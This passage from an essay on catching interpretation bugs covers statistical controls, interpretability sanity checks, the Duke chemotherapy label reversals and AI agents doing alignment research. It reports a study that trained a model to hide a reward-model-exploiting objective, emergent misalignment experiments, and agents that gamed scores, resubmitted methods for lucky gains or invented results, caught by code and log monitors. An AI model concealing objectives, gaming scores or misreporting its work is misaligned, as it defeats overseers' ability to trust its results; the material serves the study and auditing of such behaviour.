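Shuffling can't expose a clean label swap. In the invented trial, 55 of the 200 patients suffered harm, and a random shuffle puts about half of them in each group. Each group still has about half if the code then swaps them, so the average difference is zero with or without the bug, and the swapped code passes. Shuffling can show that a result depends on the labels, but not that the code reads them the right way round, because it removes the link between group and harm whose direction needs checking.

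It also matters which labels are shuffled. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that reads a broader "parent" concept from a model's representation of a narrower "child" concept. For one model, Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.018 when each child in the test set was given the wrong parent. Most of that drop was inevitable, because the method had been fitted with the correct labels and every correct answer now counted as wrong. The score could not have been higher than about 0.16. Refitting the method on shuffled labels would be a harder test, because it would show how much the method can learn when there is no real relationship between child and parent.

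Bayesian statisticians use a repeated known-answer test called simulation-based calibration. They draw a true value from the range they consider plausible, simulate data from it and run the analysis. They then draw a set number of values from the resulting estimate, for example 99, and count how many fall below the true value. Over many repeats, correct code should produce every count from 0 to 99 about equally often. If the code reverses the sign and the data are informative, the counts cluster near 0 and 99. The method can also show that margins of error are too narrow. Because it starts from simulated data, it misses any mistake made before that point.

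### Random networks as a negative control

In interpretability research, a network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the dead salmon. It has learned nothing, so a method meant to show what a network has learned should give a clearly different result for it than for a trained one.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter for a network's answer. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. The maps from gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed when the weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training.

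Another method, integrated gradients, marks each pixel as evidence for or against an answer. After randomisation, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the sizes of the values remained similar. But when the signs were included, the correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had been randomised. Plotting only the sizes, a common choice, would have hidden the fact that evidence for and against the answer had been scrambled.

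*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of images can distort this test. In its version, each image contains more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and one network learns to name the shape while another learns to name the digit. A good map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passes this version. The paper accepts that nobody should use a method whose maps don't depend on the network, but disputes which methods fail.

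The same question applies to sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a model's activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. Another language model then described each feature and predicted where it would be active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

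In a second control, which helps explain this, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. So the scores reflected something real, but much of it may have been structure in the text that survives a random network. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, whereas those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The usual scores didn't measure this difference.

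In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and about 20 active features. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally seem reasonably good. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the known features, and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones.

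They also trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, while restricting what the autoencoders could learn. The most successful restricted version kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and did as well or better at editing specific facts in the model's output.

This version is less random than it sounds, because the restricted features could still learn a lot. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A feature could meet that rule and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74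 after full training. The editing test therefore provides stronger evidence that training found meaningful features than the headline comparison suggests. On a test of whether a single feature could identify a concept, the frozen and fully trained versions both scored 0.70, so that test provides little such evidence.

### A pattern that random words reproduced

In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that language models represent hierarchies of concepts as right angles. In their account, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same code also produced right angles for nonsense categories made of unrelated words, and in an untrained network.

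The critics blame a preparatory step called whitening, which makes the words' vectors as close to perpendicular as possible. Suppose a tiny model has six words with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call the first three words "bleggs", and represent the category by their average, B = (a + b + c)/3. Call the first word a "lant", with vector a. The step from blegg to lant is a − B, and B · (a − B) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, which is a right angle. The categories mean nothing, but they pass the test. (The critics add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but their argument works with averages.)

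A real model has too many words for all of their vectors to be exactly perpendicular. But in the 2,048 dimensions of the model studied, two random directions are typically within about a degree of a right angle, so a near-right angle is weak evidence of a hierarchy.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique, said that even joy and sadness looked perpendicular, when opposites should point in opposite directions. One of the original authors replied in the comments that the critics had not estimated a vector for joy in their plot. With that vector included, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. This undermines the claim that the two are perpendicular, but the cosine is still positive, whereas the critics expected opposites to have a negative one.

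The author also agreed that the paper needed better baselines, and the team added some. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained, because the words in the smaller category were also in the larger one, as in the blegg example. When they then estimated the two categories from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, so shared words can't explain the whole pattern.

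*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) also concludes that the hierarchy is real, but explains it more simply. Words that are close in a hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text, and this is enough to produce the pattern even in word2vec, a much simpler method of turning words into vectors. The model may therefore need no special mechanism for hierarchies. The first random baseline showed that the argument was weak, but a more careful baseline was needed to measure how much of the result remained.

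### Networks built from known programs

Researchers need a network whose workings they already know to test whether a method finds the right mechanism in a network that has one, since a negative control can't show this. *Tracr* (2023) makes such networks by converting a human-readable program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

These networks look unnatural because most of their weights and activations are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to carry out known programs. During training, they ran a network on one input and replaced one component's activations with those from another input. The output had to change as the program's output would if the component belonged to the program, and stay the same if it didn't. Without the second requirement, components outside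 the program ended up affecting the output, so the "known" mechanism would have been wrong.

The researchers used 16 of the collection's 86 networks to compare methods for finding a network's circuit, the set of components that does a particular job. One method, ACDC, clearly beat another, subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison had found little difference between them.

But this ranking may not hold for ordinary models, because the way the researchers made the networks may have affected it. The method that did worse relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because of the special training, and the researchers suggest this could explain the poor result. A different gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients don't make every such method perform poorly.

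### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model to test people as well as methods. They trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this. To do so, they first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

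To check that they had planted a general objective and not just 47 separate habits, the researchers tested whether the model also exploited the other five biases. It exploited them more often after the training, even though it had never been rewarded for doing so. It also began to exploit new biases that it read about in a prompt.

Four teams who didn't know about the flaw then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of an odd behaviour and identify more than 90% of the biases.

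| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Hours until the key discovery | Total person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send prompts to the model | No | Not found after 14+ | 70+ |

The successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the training texts they received. Team 4 had no training data and identified less than 15% of the biases. This is evidence that access to training data can help an auditor a great deal, although the teams also differed in size and experience.

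The times are poor evidence about sparse autoencoders. Teams 1 and 2 started as one team. One member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, and the organisers then split the team. Team 1's time is therefore the time of the fastest person in a larger group. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the autoencoder in that solution.

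The experiment had a positive control but no negative one, because no team investigated a model without a planted flaw. It therefore can't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none. The success rate is also uncertain, since all three teams with training data would succeed about one time in twenty even if the true rate were only 37%.

### Are planted cases too easy?

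The main objection to these tests is that planted cases may be easier than real ones. The audited model's objective depended on facts spelled out in its training data, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with access to that data. A real objective might develop from many small influences that no single document describes.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give strong evidence for the objection. They studied 33 models that researchers had given unusual properties by training them further on a narrow topic, such as false facts about baking. They recorded each model's activations on the first few words of unrelated web text, both before and after this training, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference often revealed the topic. An AI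 agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent that could only prompt the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no such traces. A method that detects planted flaws could therefore be detecting the narrow training rather than the flaws themselves, and might fail on a flaw that arose some other way.

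One remedy is to make the planted cases harder. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially one small Llama model. Researchers who make a planted flaw harder to find therefore need to check again that the model still has it.

Gupta and colleagues defend testing on easy cases as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that fails on a simple network is unlikely to work on a complicated one. This is mostly convincing, and it means that failures are more informative than successes. But the argument holds only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters. Their own networks may not meet this condition, because unusually small gradients could cause a method to fail on them even if it would work on an ordinary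 model.

How much the objection matters also depends on the bug. A complete label swap reverses obvious cases as well as subtle ones, so a few obviously dangerous answers are enough to show whether a grader's labels are backwards. A few obvious lies can do the same for a probe. Easy cases are much less useful for estimating how many subtle dangers a grader misses, or for finding a bug that affects only long or unusual answers. For those purposes, the planted transcripts need to be as long, varied and ambiguous as the real ones.

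## Independent reanalysis

In an independent reanalysis, other people repeat some or all of a study and compare their result with the published one. What they can find depends mostly on which materials they start from and how much of the original team's work they reuse.

### Same code, new code, new data

Rerunning the original code on the original data shows whether that code produced the published numbers. It can expose a missing file or a typing error in a table, but it will repeat any interpretation bug in the code.

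Writing new code for the same data is a stronger check. An analyst who works from the codebook would have to make the same mistake to get the same wrong answer. But new code won't correct errors already in the data file.

Collecting new data can expose an error at any stage of the original study, but a conflicting result is hard to interpret. If a second trial finds harm where the first found benefit, the cause could be a bug, a difference between the patients or chance. Researchers who reuse the first team's scoring key or AI grader may also repeat any error in it.

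The table applies this to earlier cases. The entries are judgements about whether each kind of reanalysis would have revealed a problem.

| | Rerun the code | New code, same data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPD programme | No | Yes | Probably |
| German schoolchildren | No | No | Probably |
| Personality and politics | No | Only with a correct codebook | Yes |
| Illness and divorce | No | Yes | Probably |
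| MsbA protein | No | Yes | Yes |

### Reversed labels at Duke

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to predict which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. For each drug, they chose laboratory-grown cancer cells that were especially sensitive or especially resistant to it. They found genes whose activity differed between the two groups, then used those genes to classify patients' tumours.

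Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Baggerly and Coombes, to examine it. *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes what they found. For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke team had reported a test on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 of them sensitive and 99 resistant. The public data the team cited also covered 122 patients, but 94 were sensitive and 28 resistant. When the statisticians suggested that the labels were reversed, the Duke team replied that they were accurate.

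The Duke team had also posted a data file, but without gene or sample names. Baggerly and Coombes worked out how the team had transformed the numbers, applied the same transformation to public data on the cells, and compared rows until they had matched all 8,958 genes. They could then identify the cells the team had used, and they found that the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed. One of the cell types labeled "sensitive" to doxorubicin was NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant", and Adriamycin is a brand name for doxorubicin.

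In the patient data, only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and some appeared more than once, labelled both sensitive and resistant. The team replaced the file with a list of 80 distinct samples, but six of these were still labelled both ways. At least 29 others were listed as resistant although the original leukaemia study had classed them as sensitive.

For two more drugs, cisplatin and pemetrexed, the gene lists were off by one row, so each name belonged to a neighbouring gene. The pemetrexed labels were also reversed. After shifting the cisplatin list by a row, Baggerly and Coombes reproduced 41 of its 45 entries. The other four were for DNA-repair genes, which the Duke team had highlighted because they made the result biologically plausible. Two of those entries weren't on the chip that had produced the data.

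Every drug that Baggerly and Coombes could check in more than one source had its labels reversed in at least one of them, yet the published predictions looked good whether the labels were correct or reversed. That is suspicious, because a method that works with correct labels should fail with reversed ones. A breast cancer study reported an AUROC of 0.943 for one drug, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348. Reversing the labels alone would have given 0.057, so the study must have had some other problem.

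When they followed the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance. Correcting the labels therefore removed the finding rather than reversing it. If the method had worked, reversed labels would have steered patients towards the less suitable drug. Since it apparently did not work, the tests assigned patients to standard treatments more or less at random.

### Why the trials continued

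Three trials at Duke used these tests to choose patients' treatment and had enrolled 127 people by July 2010, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). Baggerly and Coombes first contacted the Duke team in November 2006, before any of the trials began. They published their concerns in 2007, but Duke's leaders thought the dispute was about arcane methods.

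In September 2009, the statisticians warned in a new paper that the errors might be putting patients at risk. According to a summary posted by MD Anderson, Lisa McShane, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), wrote a memo the same month about the harm that could follow if any of the tests were actually reversed. Duke suspended the trials in October.

Duke's ethics board then appointed two outside statisticians, who concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed". The trials resumed in early 2010. But the statisticians had relied on data from the Duke investigators, and they wrongly believed that no trial was using the pemetrexed test. A proper check would probably have taken four to six weeks of intensive work, and the Institute of Medicine doubts that anyone encouraged them to do it.

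In November 2009, during the review, the Duke team posted 59 samples that it had used to validate two of the tests. Baggerly and Coombes report in *Modifications to "Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines"* that at least 43 were mislabelled. Baggerly sent this analysis to Duke officials, who withheld it from the reviewers for fear of biasing them.

NCI, which also had to work with data from the investigators, couldn't reproduce the cisplatin results and asked Duke for the original records. A statistician, William Barry, found that the measurements supplied to NCI differed from those records. The test's predictions matched the supplied measurements but had no association with the correct ones. Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011.

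### The misconduct finding

In 2015 the federal Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct. Its *Findings of Research Misconduct* lists altered data, including the reversed responses of 24 of 133 patients in a manuscript on doxorubicin. Potti had also changed the cisplatin data that went to NCI. He settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Unlike a label swap, selective reversals like these can make a test with no predictive value look accurate. Suppose a useless test classifies 66 of 133 patients correctly. Swapping every patient's label would change that to 67. But reversing the recorded responses of 24 patients it got wrong would bring the total to 90, raising its accuracy from 50% to 68%.

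The reanalysis could show that labels were wrong, but not why. The misconduct finding doesn't mention the shifted gene lists or the reversed pemetrexed labels, which may well have been honest mistakes. Baggerly and Coombes had found similar ones in other laboratories' work. But the finding does cover false data about other drugs in the 2006 paper, so the case as a whole is a poor example of purely accidental error.

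### Country codes treated as a quantity

In 2015 Jean Decety and colleagues reported that children from religious homes were less generous than other children. Their study covered 1,151 children aged five to twelve in six countries, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Does Religion Matter In Determining Altruism?* (2016). The researchers measured generosity by how many stickers each child gave away in a game.

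The team meant to allow for differences between countries, but entered the country codes (1 for the United States, 2 for Canada and so on) as if they were amounts. In simplified form, the calculation was:

stickers shared = a + b × religious + c × country code

This forces sharing to change by the same amount, c, with each step up the list of countries. Shariff, Willard and colleagues (2016) show in *What is the association between religious affiliation and children’s altruism?* that the real differences don't follow this pattern. Compared with otherwise similar American children, Canadian children shared 0.29 stickers more, South African children 1.46 fewer and Turkish children 0.73 fewer. If religious families are more common where children share less, part of a difference between countries can appear as an effect of religion.

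Children from religious homes shared 0.50 fewer stickers when the analysis did not control for country. When Shariff's team gave each country its own term, the gap shrank to 0.08, which could easily be chance (p = 0.70). Children from highly religious homes still shared slightly less than those from moderately religious ones.

A quick test for this kind of mistake is to renumber the countries at random and rerun the analysis. The estimate for religion should not change. If it does, the code is treating the country numbers as quantities instead of labels.

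Shariff told ResearchGate, in an interview that HuffPost published, that journalists had asked him to comment on the study and that he requested the data after he and his colleagues noticed oddities in its analysis section. His team had published work that seemed to conflict with Decety's, which gave them a reason to examine his study closely. Anyone with the data can check the correction, so their motive matters less than it would in a dispute over opinions.

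Decety's team retracted the paper in 2019, three years after the reanalysis. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract paper claiming religious upbringing is linked to less generosity* (2019) reprints the notice, which identifies the error as the "incorrect inclusion of country of origin". That wording is slightly misleading, because including country was sensible and the mistake was treating it as a number. According to the notice, the paper's title finding, about household religiousness, remains significant.

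### A trial whose data gave different results

A reanalysis can discredit a result without establishing the correct one. In 2024 a trial of 77 autistic children reported that leucovorin, a form of folinic acid, reduced their symptoms more than a placebo. It was the largest of only five randomised trials of the drug in autistic people, according to *Largest leucovorin-autism trial retracted* (López Lloreda, 2026).

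Two paediatricians at Geisinger College of Health Sciences in the United States noticed that some numbers in the tables didn't add up. They posted their concerns online in September 2025 and contacted the journal. The trial's authors then found several errors, and the journal couldn't reproduce the published results from their dataset when it reviewed the paper. It retracted the paper in January 2026. One author, Prateek Kumar Panda, attributed the problem to unintentional errors in the statistical analysis and said the team was preparing a corrected version.

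The retraction weakens the case for the drug but doesn't show that the drug is ineffective or harmful. The published explanation doesn't identify the errors, so nobody outside the team and the journal can say whether correcting them will reverse the reported effect, eliminate it or only shrink it.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second checker helps less if they tend to miss the same bugs as the first. Suppose each misses a bug with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability q². If their mistakes have a correlation ρ (rho), the probability is:

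q² + ρq(1 − q)

The second term is the covariance, which measures how much more often both checkers miss the same bug than they would if their misses were independent. With q = 0.3 and ρ = 0, both miss 9% of bugs. With ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5%. With ρ = 1, they miss the same bugs, so the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

A weaker checker can be the better choice if their errors are independent of the first checker's. If the first checker misses 30% of bugs and the second independently misses half, both miss 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, compared with the 19.5% missed when the second checker is a more skilled colleague with correlated blind spots.

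The best-known experiment on this is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities each worked separately, producing 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

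The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Some parts of the problem were probably hard in a way that led different people to the same mistake.

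Although joint failures were far more common than the independence assumption predicted, a second program would still have been valuable. The published counts imply that when one randomly chosen program failed, another failed on the same test only about 2% of the time, so comparing two programs would have exposed about 98% of the failures.

Knight and Leveson make a similar point, and caution that they tested only one small application. Their results led to a dispute with supporters of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused these supporters of making inaccurate statements about the experiment.

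Agreement between two calculations calls for particular caution when the result is a sign, because two people who both get a sign wrong must agree, while errors in a long number usually produce different answers. Hayakawa and Kinoshita gave the muon's light-by-light term the wrong sign, and Johan Bijnens, Elisabetta Pallante and Joaquim Prades had made the same error in a separate calculation, which they corrected after Knecht and Nyffeler's work.

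Suppose two groups each have a 10% chance of getting a sign wrong. If they agree and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong falls to about 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 6%.

People who reanalyze a study can also make errors. In *Corrigendum* (2017), Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues report that they had recoded social status so that higher numbers meant higher status, but then used the old variable in part of a replication study. This gave some of their estimates the wrong sign, although their main conclusion stood. Paul Piff, whose research they were testing, and his colleagues noticed the mistake. In *Author Correction* (2026), Batruch, Sommet and Autin corrected a large replication project in which their code had 1/3 instead of −1/3. When two analyses disagree, someone has to find out why before deciding which to believe.

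### Double programming

Drug companies often use double programming to check the analysis of a clinical trial. Two programmers work from the same written specification and data, each writing a program without looking at the other's, and software compares their results value by value. When the results differ, the programmers find out why and correct whichever program is wrong, or clarify the specification if both readings of it were reasonable.

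Double programming would probably have caught the swapped groups in the COPD trial, because the error would have gone unnoticed only if the second programmer had reversed the codes too. It would have missed the error in the German school study unless one of the programmers had started from the paper questionnaires. Double programming also works better if the two programmers don't discuss how to interpret an unclear instruction, since one can easily pass a misunderstanding to the other.

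Paying two people to write every program is expensive, so companies may reserve the method for the most important results. Language models have made additional versions much cheaper, and people have begun experimenting with them again, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. The lower cost does not make the versions' mistakes less correlated.

### Journals and conferences

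Some journals rerun authors' code before publication. The *American Journal of Political Science* began requiring such checks in 2015, three years after it published one of the papers with the reversed political scale. The policy wouldn't have caught that error, but it makes sure that the files exist and work, so others can check the analysis more deeply. Data alone may not be enough. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey which found that 10 of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics* couldn't be reproduced even in principle, although the journal required authors to deposit raw data at the time.

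Machine-learning research appears mostly at conferences, which have weaker ways to correct published errors than journals do. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the largest conferences generally have no editors who can withdraw a flawed paper or attach a correction after acceptance. They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track, in which reviewers would assess challenges to earlier papers and the criticised authors could take part.

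They mainly argue that conference reviewers have only a few weeks, while a serious flaw can take much longer to find and demonstrate, and that someone who finds one afterwards gets little credit for writing it up. In one of their examples, a researcher discovered that a new training method had looked better than the standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher thought the field wouldn't value a paper about this and described it only on Twitter. A track could also give more prominence to work like the reanalysis of the study on models that learn to mislead people.

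A track for refutations could reward researchers only for overturning results, which would give critics a reason to search for the one analysis that makes a paper look wrong. Accepting careful reanalyses whatever their outcome would reduce this problem and help show how often published results hold up. Even under this proposal, publishing a critique wouldn't by itself put a warning on the original paper.

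### A dispute over controls

Some reanalyses challenge a conclusion without finding a bug. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Other researchers have reported that a small amount of good training data can reverse the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can go back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior.

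The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another model judged the answers. The first round of risky advice produced emergent misalignment, as earlier studies had found. Training on just 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the rate of bad answers, and the rate stayed low even after more training on risky advice, so the safe training appeared to give lasting protection.

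The researchers then noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent protection had depended on the length of the answers as well as whether the advice was good.

No label was reversed here, and the researchers correctly described what the percentages of bad answers measured. Rerunning or rewriting the code would have given the same results. To separate the effect of length from that of good advice, the researchers had to retrain the model on data that differed in only one of the two.

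The title suggests a stronger result than this experiment supports. Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, but the difference in length came from safe examples they had generated themselves with GPT-4o. This is a good reason to check the lengths in other realignment studies, but it doesn't show that those studies had the same flaw. The experiments also used only one base model. To defend the earlier findings, researchers could repeat the experiments on several models with answers of matched length.

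## Safety research done by AI agents

AI agents can now run a safety experiment from start to finish, choosing a method, writing the code, training a model and reporting the result. In the experiments so far, they did well when they could use a score to check whether a method worked, and badly when they had to interpret the evidence themselves. An interpretation bug in a score is especially dangerous because agents may spend hundreds of hours raising a number that no longer measures the right thing.

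### Recovering a performance gap

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents working on a problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The problem is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model that hasn't had its final training learns from a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes. Ideally, the strong model ends up better than the weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

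The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is (s − w)/(c − w), where s is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, w is the teacher's own score, and c is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adapting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared a forum and could submit ideas to a scoring server, reached 0.97 after another five days. The agents' work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. If w were 60% and c were 80%, the strong model would score 64.6% with the researchers' method and 79.4% with the agents' method.

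Anthropic then took the two best methods the agents had developed on chat tasks and tested them on mathematics and coding tasks the agents hadn't seen. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single trial with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't show that the approach fails on large models. Still, Anthropic thinks its agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they are given.

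Some agents also found ways to get right answers without learning from the teacher. Their scores were real, but PGR no longer measured how much of the performance gap was recovered by learning from the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

An ordinary bug could do more damage. If the scoring code swapped w and c, the formula would become (s − c)/(w − c), which equals 1 − PGR. The agents' 0.97 would become 0.03 and the researchers' 0.23 would become 0.77, and both would still look like normal scores. In a study by people, this would spoil one comparison. But agents use the score to decide what to try next, so they would abandon good methods and refine bad ones, much as GPT-2 learned to write obscene text when a flipped sign reversed its reward.

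Nothing suggests that Anthropic's code had this fault. Scoring two models whose correct scores are already known would expose it. The teacher should score 0, and a model trained on correct answers should score 1.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model.

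Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which scores uneven results lower than an ordinary average does. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark gets zero overall.

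The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. On all ten behaviours, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison.

The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had worked on. But each researcher submitted an idea after up to eight hours and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how well the method works. If 150 useless methods were each tested on 200 questions, with the model right half the time,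 the highest score would be about 9 points too high by chance.

To catch invalid entries, one monitor read each method's code before it ran, and another compared the code with the agent's description of it. A third searched the agents' logs after the runs. Through this search, 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) were confirmed as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The paper doesn't report any of these as its best method. Nobody knows how many invalid entries the monitors missed, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

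Someone who read only that every reported method passed the paper's test for loss of general ability would be misled, because a method fails only if its drop is too large to be noise. With 200 questions, a model can lose about 11 points and still pass. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. If training had no real effect, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in 1,000 times. The runs aren't fully independent, since some share a starting model, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues state that the test rules out a collapse in ability but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

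### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

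The agents handled the engineering almost without help, but both papers got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. According to the summary of the experts' comments, the agents' "conclusions did not follow from the evidence". One agent had to find a warning sign that a model was receiving data unlike its training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Like an interpretation bug, this error leads readers to believe something the experiment didn't show, but it is a different kind of error because the numbers may have been right.

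An AI reviewer had already told the agent that six hand-designed statistics couldn't support such a broad claim, but the agent responded mainly by adding caveats. In general, the AI reviews raised many of the experts' criticisms but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents gave both similar weight, a problem that better error detection alone would not have fixed.

Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and each time the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check, found the problem. In another case, repeating an experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. This check was good practice, but the agent may have made it only because the result contradicted its conclusion. We can't tell from the log whether it would have checked as carefully if the faulty result had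 agreed.

The study covers only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar problems. Stronger systems may do better, but the researchers couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its abilities in AI research.

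*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four earlier projects that agents carried out mostly alone, using models from 2025. Three failed. In one of these, a silent error in the code gave the model zeros in place of the rewards it was supposed to learn from. The program didn't crash, and other parts of the model kept learning. The agents had also rebuilt the standard method for comparison, and its published result served as a positive control. An AI evaluator later noticed that the rebuilt version performed 95% below the published level.

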